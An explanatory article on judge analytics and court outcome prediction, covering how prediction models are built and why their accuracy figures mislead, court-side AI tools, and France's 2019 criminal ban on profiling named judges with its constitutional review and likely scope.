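# Regulating predictive analytics about judges and court outcomes

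## What judge analytics and court outcome prediction are

Judge analytics is the use of software to produce statistics or predictions about how a named judge decides cases. Outcome prediction is the broader practice of estimating how a court will decide a case, with or without data on the judge. Lawyers, companies and researchers use both to study courts. Courts themselves use related software to find earlier rulings, summarise files and draft decisions. Governments have reacted very differently. France made the analysis of named judges a crime in 2019, while American companies sell it by subscription.

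Lawyers have always tried to predict court decisions. In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, proposed a theory in which knowing the law means being able to predict what courts will do. The survey *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023) links today's prediction research to that theory.

Software has mainly reduced the labour needed to analyse judges' decisions. McGill and Salyzyn (2021), in *Judging by the Numbers*, illustrate this with two Canadian studies by the legal scholar Sean Rehaag of applications to the Federal Court for permission to challenge refugee claim decisions. The 2012 study covered 23,000 applications, which took hundreds of hours to code by hand. It found that the share of applications granted ranged from 1% to 77% across judges. For a 2018 update, Rehaag adapted another academic's computer program to code the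 applications, and a comparable study took far less labour.

### Describing, predicting and recommending

Analytics can describe the past, predict what will happen or recommend what to do. Descriptive statistics about a judge can include the share of motions (requests for a ruling during a case) the judge grants, how long the judge takes to decide them, and the share of the judge's decisions that appeal courts reverse. American products also show the average damages a judge awards and how likely the judge is to find a patent unenforceable, according to *Get to Know Your Judge, for a Fee*.

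Such figures are easy to misread. McGill and Salyzyn imagine a judge who denies bail to racialised defendants in 80% of cases, while colleagues deny it in 50% to 60%. The gap would look damning to a reader who didn't know that the judge is new and has denied bail in four of only five hearings, while the colleagues have held an average of 300.

Lawyers often call this work profiling, which EU data protection law defines as any automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. *Profiling of judges* (Shefet, 2020) distinguishes profiling from rating websites such as The Robing Room, where outsiders post comments and scores. A profiling service processes data itself, usually public rulings.

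Outcome prediction does not require a judge's name. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024) sets a typical task using cases from the UK employment tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. A model receives the facts and claims and picks one of four labels: the claimant wins, loses, partly wins, or "other".

Knowing which judge will hear a case may help predict its outcome. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) found that models each trained on a single French appeal judge's child custody rulings predicted better than a model trained on many judges' rulings, despite having far fewer rulings to learn from. Zambrano chose custody because French law gives judges unusually wide discretion there, so the result may not carry over to areas with tighter rules.

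A tool that recommends or drafts a ruling goes a step further, because it gives the person deciding the case a proposed answer. Product names don't reliably show which tools do this. The "Predictive Justice" platform of the Court of Appeal in Brescia, Italy, helps users find past rulings that resemble their own legal problem, according to IRCAI's *Predictive Justice (Giustizia Predittiva)*. A Bulgarian tool has "prediction of outcomes" in its name but also generates draft judicial acts. It appears in the *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) from the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a body of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation.

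### One dispute, two kinds of tool

Who uses the software matters a great deal for regulation. Party-side tools are those that litigants, lawyers, insurers or researchers use outside the court, and court-side tools are those that judges, clerks or court managers use.

A joinery firm fits out a hotel and sends a bill for €80,000. The hotel refuses to pay because the doors have warped. The joiner's lawyer may sue in the city where the hotel company has its head office or in the town where the hotel stands, and each court has one commercial judge. Before filing, the lawyer looks up both judges on a subscription service. The city judge has decided 30 comparable claims and awarded the full price in 21 of them. The town judge has decided 28 and cut the price for defects in 19, but usually decides four months faster.

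The service then combines these records with the facts of the claim and estimates the chance of recovering at least €60,000 at 65% in the city and 45% in the town. The lawyer files in the city. The lawyer also commissions an expert report on the doors, because the judge there often cites such reports, and uses the 65% estimate to work out what settlement the joiner should accept.

Forum shopping means choosing the court where a claim is most likely to succeed, while judge shopping means choosing the individual judge. Here, choosing the court also determines the judge, because each court has only one judge for such cases. Where a court assigns cases at random among many judges, a judge's record is less useful for choosing where to sue, but it still helps a lawyer shape the argument once the judge is assigned.

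The hotel's lawyer works alone and has no subscription to an analytics tool. Satterthwaite (2025), the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, raises this imbalance in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*. Detailed predictions about individual judges allow "highly calculated choices of forum", and only big firms can afford many of the specialist tools.

The parties don't settle, and the file reaches the city judge. The court's software has already labelled it a building-defects claim and summarised both sides' arguments. A similar-case retrieval tool, which finds earlier rulings in cases like this one, shows the judge five. In four, the court cut the price by between a fifth and a third. The software also drafts a ruling awarding €60,000, which the judge can sign, change or discard. If the judge changes the award to the full €80,000, some systems issue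 a deviation alert, a warning that the ruling differs from earlier ones in similar cases.

An error in the lawyer's service costs the joiner money, through a badly chosen court or a poor settlement, but the judge still hears the case afresh. An error in the court's software can end up in the judgment. For example, if the summary leaves out the expert's finding that the hotel had stored the doors in a damp cellar, the judge may never weigh it. Satterthwaite gives this kind of omission as a reason it is hard to separate tools that merely assist a judge from tools that interfere in the decision.

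The usual safeguard is to keep a human in charge, but people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. A busy judge has good reason to trust a tidy draft. Satterthwaite points out that full checking would also use up much of the time the tool saves. In its AI charter, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2026) warns of a longer-term danger, that over-reliance on technology may freeze the development of case law.

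### Who uses the tools, and why

Litigation lawyers are the main customers for party-side tools. According to the trade directory Legaltech Hub's *Litigation Analytics*, they want to know how likely a judge is to grant a motion, whether a case is likely to settle and for how much, and how the opposing firm has fared in the past. *Data in the Court*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, reports that in-house legal teams use the same data to choose outside firms.

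Legal analytics was already in common use at large American and international law firms by 2020. McGill and Salyzyn cite a survey from that year of 163 professionals at large law firms, in which 70% of the firms used it. This figure probably overstates the use of judge analytics, because "legal analytics" also covers data on parties and law firms, and because LexisNexis, which sells such products, helped run the survey.

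Litigation funders pay for other people's lawsuits in return for a share of the winnings, so a forecast directly affects whether they invest. Analytics tools offer them estimates of a claim's outcome, cost and length, as Litigation Finance Insider's *Hunting elephants* describes. The advisory firm Westfleet Advisors counted at least 44 funders, which committed more than $3.2 billion to US lawsuits in 2022, according to Axios' *AI tells lawyers how judges are likely to rule* (2023). Insurers make the same calculation when they decide whether to settle a claim against a policyholder and how much money to set aside for it.

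Researchers usually have a different purpose. Rehaag's figures are less useful for choosing a court than for asking why the outcome of a refugee claim should depend on which judge is assigned the case. Journalists and campaigners can ask the same question, and judges can look up their own records. McGill and Salyzyn count this among the benefits of judge analytics, because a judge may not be aware of a pattern across hundreds of separate decisions.

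Judges use AI to search for precedents, summarise evidence, predict outcomes and draft routine orders. Court managers use it to sort incoming cases, assign them and decide which are urgent. CEPEJ's register lists 176 digital and AI tools for justice systems, mostly European. Of the 51 it added in 2025, 33 support decisions and only two predict the outcome of litigation (a tool can fall into more than one category). The register probably undercounts commercial prediction services, because CEPEJ gathers its entries mainly through a network of member states. CEPEJ has received no reports of a court decision process that runs without any human supervision.

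A lot of AI use by judges and court staff is unofficial. Satterthwaite cites a 2023 UNESCO survey in which up to 44% of people working in justice systems had used AI for their work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines on it. A law or court policy that covers only software the court has bought would therefore not apply to a judge who pastes a file into a public chatbot.

### Why open data came first

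Judge analytics and court outcome prediction both need a body of rulings to analyze. For most of legal history, judgments sat in paper files and printed reports, and the reports carried only the cases that an editor thought important. Open data of court decisions is the bulk publication of rulings in a form that computers can process. It lets an outsider work through every available decision of a court, including the routine ones, which reveal a judge's habits.

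Harvard's Caselaw Access Project scanned 40 million pages of American court decisions and turned them into a dataset of 6.7 million cases. France passed a law in 2016 to open its case law to the public, and the free database Judilibre now includes the civil rulings of French appeal courts. In the United States, court filings are also public records, so companies can study a case's motions and timetable as well as its result.

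Published court data can be inconsistent and incomplete. The founders of Lex Machina, an American analytics company that LexisNexis later bought, found that patent infringement cases did not always contain the exact phrase they were searching for. McGill and Salyzyn report that the team spent about 100,000 hours sorting and correcting records by hand. They also mention three related decisions, issued by one judge within a few months, that spelled the judge's name three different ways. Many rulings never enter a database because the judge gave the reasons aloud or gave none.

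Open data also created the political problem, because anyone with modest programming skills can compare judges on the same court once their rulings appear online under their names. A government that wants open courts but dislikes these comparisons can remove the names, restrict how people use them, or accept the comparisons.

### What a regulator has to decide

Two concerns in the debate, judicial independence and court backlogs, often conflict. Judicial independence is a judge's freedom to decide on the law and the facts without pressure from government, superiors, parties or the public. A backlog is the stock of cases filed but not yet decided. Court managers track it through the clearance rate, which is the number of cases decided in a period divided by the number filed in that period. When the rate is above 100%, the backlog shrinks. Courts adopt AI largely in the hope of deciding cases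 faster, but the tools expected to save the most time are often those most directly involved in the decision itself.

A regulator therefore faces two questions: who may study judges, and what may influence a judge?

The parties to a case are the main users of analytics about judges. Free speech and public scrutiny are reasons to allow these analytics. The reasons against are the risk of forum shopping and the worry that judges will drift towards the average to avoid standing out. On forum shopping, McGill and Salyzyn argue that if the data show that one judge punishes members of a particular group more harshly in comparable cases, it is hard to blame a member of that group for trying to avoid that judge.

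The question of influence on judges arises mainly when courts themselves use predictive software. People disagree about who should design the software, who should check it and whether a judge can ignore it without consequences. A country can regulate this software without regulating the profiling of judges, or the other way round. In the invented dispute, a ban on profiling judges would stop the lawyer's search but leave the draft ruling untouched, while a law on court software would affect only the draft ruling.

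The jurisdictions in the following sections have settled on quite different combinations:

- France forbids the reuse of judges' identities to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices.
- The United States leaves judge analytics open, and public court records feed a commercial market in it.
- The European Union treats AI that helps judges research and apply the law as a high-risk system, which its AI Act allows but subjects to special duties, most of them from December 2027.
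- Estonia became famous for a reported "robot judge", though its automation concerns the order for payment, a simplified procedure in which a court orders a debtor to pay unless the debtor objects.
- China gives its judges similar-case retrieval and deviation alerts, and Satterthwaite warns that tools which monitor their decisions may increase political oversight.
- Brazil uses AI widely in its courts, under rules from its National Council of Justice.
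- India is piloting court AI while its Supreme Court works on draft regulations; the court already uses AI to translate legal documents between English and ten local languages, as Fortune (2024) reported.

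## How predictions of court outcomes are made and how accurate they are

A program that predicts court outcomes finds patterns linking the features of past cases to their results, then applies those patterns to a new case. Published accuracy figures range from little better than guessing to 99%. Much of that variation comes from the design of the tests, especially what information the program was given and how common the most frequent outcome was.

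### From past rulings to a probability

Developers begin by collecting rulings and labelling each with its outcome. Many rulings don't fit a simple win or loss. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) sorted each US justice's vote into "reverse", "affirm" or "other", because some votes neither upheld nor overturned the lower court. Labels can also be wrong. When Zambrano asked law students to label French custody rulings, they made more mistakes than a language model did. The students often mistook what the lower court had decided, because the appeal rulings recounted several earlier decisions.

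Developers choose the inputs, which can include the facts, the type of claim, the lawyers, the court and the judge. Some programs use the text of documents, while others use fields that people have filled in by hand. Katz and colleagues used hand-coded fields such as the legal issue and the court the case came from. They also calculated others, such as how often each justice had voted to reverse and how far the justice's usual political leaning was from that of the lower court's ruling.

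During training, the program is adjusted to fit cases with known outcomes. The Supreme Court model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of questions to a case, such as whether the lower court's ruling was liberal, and ends in a predicted vote. Because each tree is trained on a different random part of the data, the trees have different errors, and averaging their predictions cancels out some of those errors.

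Developers then test the program on cases it hasn't seen, preferably later ones. Katz and colleagues trained their model only on terms before the one it was predicting, then moved forward a year and did the same again. A test that mixes all the years together is easier, because the model can use a judge's rulings from 2012 to predict the same judge's rulings in 2010.

The program usually reports a probability, such as the 65% chance of success in the invented hotel dispute. That number is useful only if claims rated at 65% succeed about 65 times in 100, a property called calibration. Most studies instead report accuracy, the share of cases in which the outcome rated most likely actually occurred. An accurate program can still be badly overconfident, and its percentages could then mislead a lawyer who uses them to price a settlement.

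### The founding studies

An accuracy figure means little without the base rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common outcome. If a court rejects 80% of appeals, a program that always predicts rejection is 80% accurate, even though it cannot identify any of the appeals that will succeed.

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) drew wide attention to prediction from text. The court hears complaints that European states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The study covered 584 cases about inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. For each of these rights, a program counted how often the 2,000 most common words and short phrases appeared in each case, and grouped related phrases into 30 topics. It then learned which phrases and topics were associated with a violation.

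The model was right in 79% of cases on average, ranging from 75% in cases about inhuman treatment to 84% in cases about fair trials. The researchers had picked equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so the base rate was 50%. This makes the improvement over guessing easy to see, but the court's real caseload isn't balanced, so the 79% figure doesn't apply to it.

The program predicted results more accurately from the court's account of the facts (76%) than from its section on the law (62%). Aletras and colleagues saw some support in this for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to formal rules. Their caution about this interpretation was justified, because 360 of the 584 cases had no separate law section to analyze.

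The Supreme Court study was much larger, covering about 28,000 decisions and 240,000 individual votes from 1816 to 2015. Katz and colleagues predicted 70.2% of the decisions and 71.9% of the votes correctly. As a baseline, they used a rule that guesses the most common outcome of the previous ten terms, which was right for 67.5% of decisions and 66.2% of votes. They chose this rule over always guessing "reverse" because, although that guess would have been right in 63% of cases over the last 35 terms, the court affirmed more often than it reversed for most of its history.

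Using two centuries of data, the sophisticated model was less than three percentage points more accurate than the simple ten-term rule on decisions and nearly six points more accurate on votes. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because the researchers chose the ten-term window with hindsight. But the model correctly predicted only half of the reversals. It also lost ground to the simple rules in the period most relevant to lawyers today, the tenure of Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005.

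Human experts also find the US Supreme Court hard to predict. They wrongly predicted 34.7% of its unanimous decisions in the 2002 term, according to Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2012), *Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes*. The paper's algorithm predicted justices' votes more accurately than the experts did, but it worked out each justice's vote from the other justices' votes in the same case, which nobody outside the court knows before the ruling.

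### Predicting results that are already in the text

Many studies have a problem known as leakage, in which information about the result gets into the inputs. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) separates three tasks that researchers often call prediction. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in a judgment that states it. Outcome-based categorisation means sorting finished judgments by result after removing the verdict. Only outcome forecasting is limited to information available before the ruling.

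The study by Aletras and colleagues is an example of categorisation. They had no access to the parties' applications and briefs, so they used the published judgments instead, and acknowledged this. This weakens the study because a court writes its account of the facts when it already knows the result. In the hotel dispute, a judge who blames the hotel for the warped doors will describe the damp cellar where it stored them, while a judge who blames the joiner may leave the cellar out. A program can pick up this difference from the judgment, but the joiner's lawyer has no judgment to analyse when deciding whether to sue.

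Studies of France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation, have reported accuracy of 97% to 99%, but a program can get a near-perfect score by spotting a drafting convention. Zambrano points out that the court traditionally introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and with "alors que" when it allows one.

In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions, or about 7%, clearly used suitable data. They also cite an experiment on Strasbourg cases that directly measured the effect of the choice of data. The best model scored 0.92 on facts taken from final judgments, but only 0.64 on the summaries that the court publishes after receiving a complaint. Both numbers are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of the model's "violation"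 answers that are correct with the share of real violations it finds.

The 12 sound studies reported accuracy and similar scores between 56% and 79%. Programs that read the claims or complaints filed by one side reached 61% to 67%. One that combined hand-coded data on Supreme Court cases with the oral argument reached 74%, though a litigant would get that forecast only after paying most of the legal costs. Medvedeva and McBride recommend the stricter test of recording predictions for pending cases and waiting for the rulings.

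They blame part of the problem on researchers who never decide who will use their system or at what stage of a case. Research in South Korea has a similar gap between engineers and lawyers. Choi and Oh (2026) reviewed the country's work on judgment prediction in *Governing adjudication with AI* and found no study written jointly by an engineer and a jurist, and no legal study that evaluated a Korean model. The gap now matters in practice because Korea's Supreme Court adopted an AI roadmap in December 2025 that includes improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending.

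Choi and Oh want developers to predict guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence separately, because Korean criminal procedure treats them as distinct stages. Zambrano describes a Taiwanese study whose model did not separate guilt from sentence. It predicted sentences with 81% accuracy, but it put acquittals in the same category as prison terms of under four months, although these are very different outcomes for a defendant. That category held 57% of cases. Choi and Oh also want courts to start with simple models whose reasons a lawyer can follow, and to settle the rules on access to data before they deploy anything.

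### Large language models

Large language models bring a new form of leakage, because their training text may include the judgment they're supposed to predict. In early experiments for *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues noticed that models had memorised Strasbourg cases, especially famous ones. They therefore tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 30 free-speech cases published from April 2025 onwards.

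This reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the model's training data ran to the end of August 2025 and about half of the cases could have been in it. Waiting for newer judgments would be safer but would leave fewer cases to test. The model also received the facts as stated in the final judgments and a list of the precedents the court had cited. No litigant would have either before the ruling, so any bias from the design probably overstates the model's accuracy.

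Even so, the model barely beat the base rate. The court had found a violation in 17 (77%) of the 22 cases for which the researchers reported results, so a program that always answers "violation" would get 17 right. GPT-5.4 got 18 right with only basic instructions, and 17 with either an expert's step-by-step guide to the legal test or the court's own handbook.

The expert's guide did improve the model's written reasoning. Three law students compared each answer with the court's own analysis and rated the guided answers 4.45 out of 5 for thoroughness and the unguided ones 3.95. But thoroughness was almost unrelated to whether the prediction was right. In one case, a Turkish prison had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The court accepted this because staff couldn't reasonably check large volumes of loose paper for hidden messages. The model's analysis omitted this practical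 point. A persuasive legal explanation therefore gives a client only weak evidence that the forecast is reliable.

The test is too small to show what language models can't do. It covered one right and one model, and OpenAI released a stronger one before the project ended. It does show that an accuracy of around 80% can contain almost no forecasting skill, which becomes clearer when the main studies stand next to their base rates:

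| Study | Cases tested | Accuracy | Base rate | Source of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletras and colleagues | 584 Strasbourg cases | 79% | 50% | Finished judgments |
| Katz and colleagues | About 28,000 US Supreme Court decisions | 70.2% | 67.5% | Data available before the ruling |
| Zambrano, model trained on many judges | 2,376 French custody rulings | 87.5% | 68% | Facts extracted from finished rulings |
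| Raina and colleagues | 22 Strasbourg free-speech cases | 77–82% | 77% | Finished judgments |

### How much the judge's identity adds

Zambrano's custody study provides the most direct measure of how much a judge's record helps predict outcomes. Models of single judges outperformed a general model, with the best single-judge model scoring 92.85 out of 100 and the best general model 82.63. These are F1 scores averaged across the three possible outcomes: the child lives with the mother, with the father, or with each in turn.

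That comparison exaggerates the gain, because it uses the judge with the best result out of 13 and the two models were tested on different cases. Zambrano also made a fairer comparison, testing both models on the same judge's cases with three standard algorithms. The single-judge model predicted better for all 13 judges with one algorithm and for nine with each of the other two. Averaged over the judges, the gain was roughly three to six points, depending on the algorithm.

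Several features of the study make even this gain uncertain. The test sets for single judges held only about 60 to 165 rulings. Each child in a family counts as a separate ruling, and siblings often get the same arrangement, so the number of independent decisions was smaller still. Most of the judges sat in one city, so a model of the judge also learned about local families and lawyers. Zambrano chose inputs that the parties could know in advance, such as what each parent asked for, but a language model extracted them from finished rulings. One input, each parent's fitness, is partly for the court to decide.

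Other work also finds that the judge's identity helps predict outcomes. In a 2020 study of the Strasbourg court that Zambrano cites, a model given only the surnames of the judges on a case reached 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But the judges' names also carry information about the period and the section of the court, and so about the kinds of cases it was hearing.

### When a judge's record is too short

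Commercial tools often show a simple percentage for each judge, but chance alone can make an ordinary judge look unusual. For example, on a court where judges allow 20% of appeals on average, a judge who has allowed 18 of 60, or 30%, seems to allow them one and a half times as often as average.

A 95% interval is the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with a record. The interval for 18 out of 60 is about 20% to 43% by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, so the judge may be average for the court or twice as lenient.

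A judge whose true rate of allowing appeals is exactly 20% has about a 4% chance of allowing at least 18 of 60. On a court of 50 such judges, about two would look at least this lenient through luck. A lawyer who searches the whole court for its most lenient judge is likely to find one of them, but that judge's chance of allowing the next client's appeal is still 20%.

More data narrows the range. If the judge had allowed 180 of 600 appeals, the interval would be about 26% to 34%, and chance would no longer plausibly explain the gap. But few judges have 600 comparable rulings, and a lawyer wants the record for one type of claim, perhaps against one type of defendant. Each filter shrinks the sample. In the hotel dispute, the city judge had awarded the full price in 21 of 30 comparable claims. The lawyer saw a rate of 70%, but those rulings are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from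 about 52% to 83%.

When a percentage is based on a judge's record in only a few cases, developers can make it less misleading by showing the uncertainty interval or by adjusting the estimate towards the court's average. Neither method corrects for an unrepresentative set of cases.

### Missing cases and uneven caseloads

Most disputes that settle never produce a ruling, and the terms usually stay private. The cases that do reach a ruling aren't a random sample, because parties tend to settle when they agree on who would win. Suppose 100 tenants sue their landlords over repairs. The landlords pay to settle the 50 strongest claims, and the tenants win 15 of the 50 that reach judgment. A database of rulings shows a success rate of 30%, although 65 of the 100 tenants got something. A tenant with a strong claim who relies on the 30% figure may settle for far too little.

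Courts also filter cases. In 2015 the Strasbourg court delivered 891 judgments on the merits and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications, according to Aletras and colleagues. The court doesn't report those failed applications in its database. A program trained on the judgments therefore can't predict the most likely outcome, which is that an application never reaches a judgment on the merits. National courts create similar gaps when they publish only some of their rulings.

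Comparisons between judges can also mislead because judges on the same court may receive different kinds of cases. One may specialise in complex claims, or sit in a district where more people lack lawyers. A low success rate before that judge may reflect the caseload, the judge or both. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, as summarised by Zambrano, found that asylum claims from vulnerable groups went disproportionately to judges who rarely granted asylum. The researchers picked three judges from each extreme, and outcomes for LGBTQIA+ claimants were 54% better before the generous judges. A large gap was to be expected from this selection, and without random assignment it is hard to say how much of the gap the judges caused.

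Software that compares judges can adjust for differences between their cases that appear in the data, such as the type of claim or whether a party had a lawyer, but not for differences that no database records, such as a weak witness or a missing document. Where a court assigns cases at random, these unrecorded differences tend to even out between judges over many cases, which makes the comparison much more trustworthy.

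## France: the ban on profiling named judges

France publishes judges' names in the rulings it puts online, but makes it a crime to use those names to study how individual judges decide. Parliament passed the ban in 2019, and the maximum penalty is five years in prison. The ban mainly affects tools used by litigants and their lawyers. Lawyers and companies may still predict the outcome of a case from its facts, and courts may use their own predictive software.

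### How Supra Legem led to the ban

The Digital Republic Act of October 2016 committed France to publishing all its court rulings free of charge. Courts had previously published only a selection of legally interesting rulings. Parliament added the change by amendment, without studying its likely effects, according to *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (Ludet, 2025). Daniel Ludet, an honorary judge of the Cour de cassation, chaired a working group that reviewed the policy for the justice minister. Bertrand Louvel, the president of the Cour de cassation in 2016, hoped that putting all case law online would make decisions more consistent and easier to predict.

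In the same year, Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine-learning expert, published an analysis of French asylum decisions. Some judges had rejected almost every request, while others had rejected very few. Benesty also created Supra Legem, a non-profit website where anyone could follow these differences and look for bias in other kinds of cases, according to Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019).

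Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen, the legal scholars who wrote that article, found the evidence of bias compelling because the sample was large and the courts distributed cases at random. That inference depends on whether the distribution was in fact random. French courts publish no dissenting opinions, so when a panel decides a case, a statistic attached to one judge's name may reflect the views of that judge's colleagues.

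One of Supra Legem's two makers, who blogs as pommedeterresautee, writes in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* that the pair built the site for tax work, to find rulings that went a particular way, and not to score judges. They used machine learning to tag each ruling with its topics and the winning side, and judges' names did not improve their model. Names did help in Zambrano's custody study, but Zambrano was forecasting results, while Supra Legem's makers were searching for legal arguments.

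Judges objected quickly. Lower-court judges sent Benesty many emails, and a union of administrative judges published several critical articles. Administrative courts hear disputes between people and the state, including many immigration cases.

In 2017 a government commission under the law professor Loïc Cadiet heard from the judges' unions before it proposed rules for open data. pommedeterresautee summarises the ministry's notes of the hearings. One union of administrative judges complained that Supra Legem had classified judges by their rulings on foreigners, and feared that parties would use such labels to demand a judge's removal from a case. The Union syndicale des magistrats (USM), the largest union in the ordinary courts, warned of pressure on judges from the media, their superiors and their own career hopes. The Syndicat de la magistrature, another judges' union, opposed removing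 names on the principle that judges must not hide. The commission's report, available from the government site Vie publique, set out arguments for and against keeping judges' names in published rulings.

Parliament chose to publish judges' names but punish their use for profiling. On 3 November 2018, Forteza and Belhamiti (2018) proposed in *Amendement n° CL721* to forbid any reuse of judges' names, while noting that no European country then hid them. That amendment lapsed. Twelve days later, Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Amendement n° 1425* a narrower ban on reusing names to profile judges, and the National Assembly, the lower house, adopted it. The sponsors wanted to prevent rankings showing that one judge is harsher than another, or that a judge sides more often with women who sue than with men.

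The USM still wanted the names removed. According to USM (2025), it sent deputies and the ministry a note about the risks to court staff on 19 November 2018, but the note had no effect.

### What Article 33 forbids

Article 33 of Law 2019-222 bans anyone from reusing the "identity data" of judges or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices, "real or supposed". The official gazette, the Journal officiel (2019), published the law on 24 March 2019. The ban appears in identical words in the code for the ordinary courts and the code for the administrative courts.

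The French term for the first group, *magistrats*, includes prosecutors as well as judges. The clerks keep the court's records and certify its decisions. The ban does not cover lawyers, so it does not stop a company from calculating a lawyer's success rate. In 2025 Green deputies in the Assemblée nationale proposed extending it to lawyers because they feared misleading rankings based on supposed wins.

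The four verbs overlap, but together they cover almost everything a judge analytics product does:

- A website evaluates a judge if it gives the judge a score for fairness.
- It analyses the judge if it calculates the share of bail requests the judge grants.
- It compares judges if it ranks them by the damages they award.
- It predicts a judge's practices if it estimates how that judge will rule on the next claim.

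The lawyer in the invented hotel dispute relied on the last three when choosing between the city and the town.

The words "purpose or effect" widen the ban further. A company that set out to study rent disputes could break it if its product also revealed how each judge decides them. French criminal law normally requires intent for an offence this serious, so a prosecutor would probably still have to prove that the company knew what its product revealed. Because the ban covers "real or supposed" practices, a company cannot defend itself by saying that its figures were wrong.

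Article 33 takes its penalties from existing articles of the Penal Code. Article 226-18 punishes collecting personal data by unfair or unlawful means with up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. French law generally multiplies the maximum fine by five for companies, which raises it to €1.5 million. Articles 226-24 and 226-31 add penalties for companies and individuals, which can include a ban on practising the profession in which the person committed the offence. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, can also impose sanctions.

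### The constitutional ruling

Before the law took effect, a group of deputies challenged the ban in the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court. They argued that the ban breached equality before the law and the right to a fair trial, because knowing more about how judges rule would put litigants on a more equal footing.

The court rejected the challenge on 21 March 2019, in decision 2019-778 DC. It reasoned that parliament wanted to stop people from processing personal data to build profiles of justice professionals from their rulings. In its view, such profiles could lead to pressure on judges or to strategies for choosing a court, and so distort how justice works. The court found that the ban drew no unjustified distinction between litigants and did not upset the balance between the parties' rights.

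The court gave this reasoning in two short paragraphs and cited no evidence that profiling had caused either harm. It did not discuss freedom of expression in connection with the ban, because the deputies had raised it only against the rules on obtaining copies of judgments. It added its standard statement that the provision breached no other constitutional requirement.

In the same decision, the Conseil constitutionnel was stricter about another rule in Article 33, which let outsiders see only the result of any judgment that followed a private hearing. The Conseil struck down this rule because the restriction applied automatically, even when no interest such as privacy justified it. Critics could make the same complaint about the profiling ban, which has no exception for research or journalism.

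The court approved only the sentence of the law that contains the ban and did not rule on the next one, which sets the penalties. A French defendant can ask for a constitutional review of a law already in force, but normally only if the court has not yet approved it. A defendant could therefore still challenge the five-year maximum.

### Six test cases

Ludet's working group found no prosecutions, so the limits of the ban depend on its wording and on how its sponsors and the constitutional court understood it. The sponsors and the court both linked the ban to the identity data in rulings that courts publish electronically. That reading is narrower than the wording, which does not specify where the data must come from.

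**A table of one judge's asylum rulings** is the clearest breach. Suppose a charity downloads 200 rulings under one judge's name and publishes the share of claims the judge rejected. The charity has analysed the judge's practice, even if it compares the judge with nobody and charges nothing. Rehaag's Canadian refugee studies would face the same obstacle in France.

**Court-level statistics without names.** A company may report that one appeal court awards more for whiplash than another, because the comparison doesn't use any judge's identity. Litigants can use these lawful figures to choose a court strategically, even though preventing such choices was one of the constitutional court's two reasons for upholding the ban. The position is less clear where a court has only one judge for a type of case, as in the hotel dispute, because anyone who knows the court can tell whose record it is even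 if the company doesn't name the judge.

A law professor who criticises one judgment in an academic article and mentions the judge is probably safe under the narrow reading, because the professor has not processed data to build a profile. Verfassungsblog treats this as less certain, since "analyse" could in principle cover traditional commentary that attributes a legal doctrine to particular judges. A statistical study of named judges is much riskier. Replacing the names with codes would reduce the risk, but the law does not specify how thoroughly a researcher must disguise the judges, and colleagues may recognise one from the court, the dates and the type of case.

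A lawyer who writes in private notes after a hearing that the judge dislikes long speeches is recording an observation, not reusing published data. If the same lawyer downloads the judge's rulings and calculates a success rate, the ban seems to apply even if the lawyer never publishes the result, though nobody outside the firm is likely to find out.

French criminal law applies when at least part of the offence takes place in France, so a foreign company that sells profiles of French judges to lawyers in Paris runs a real risk of prosecution. A company that does all its work abroad for foreign clients faces much less risk. Ludet concludes that offences committed from abroad make the ban ineffective in practice.

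A user might ask a chatbot how a named judge rules. Whether the ban applies depends on how the chatbot produces its answer. If it retrieves the judge's published rulings and counts the results, someone has reused identity data to analyse a judge, but it is unclear whether that person is the user, the chatbot's operator or both. An operator could argue that it provides a general tool and never intended to profile anyone. If the chatbot only repeats newspaper reports about the judge, the ban does not cover the answer under the narrow reading, because the information does not come from published rulings.

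### Objections and replies

The objection to the ban on research grounds rests on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. A state may restrict this freedom only if it has a legitimate aim, sets out the restriction in a clear law and goes no further than necessary. An article on Verfassungsblog accepts that France can point to a legitimate aim, because the European Court of Human Rights has allowed states to protect judges from destructive and unfounded attacks. French judges had also argued that statistics published under their names would push them to rule more like the average judge.

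Langford and Madsen think the ban fails the other two tests because it is so broad that researchers cannot tell what it permits, and because five years in prison is too severe a penalty for studying public documents. They also suspect that the ban was meant to prevent the exposure of bias and inconsistency rather than to keep judges safe. They have an interest in the question, since they study the behaviour of judges and worry about what the ban means for their own work on French judges in international courts.

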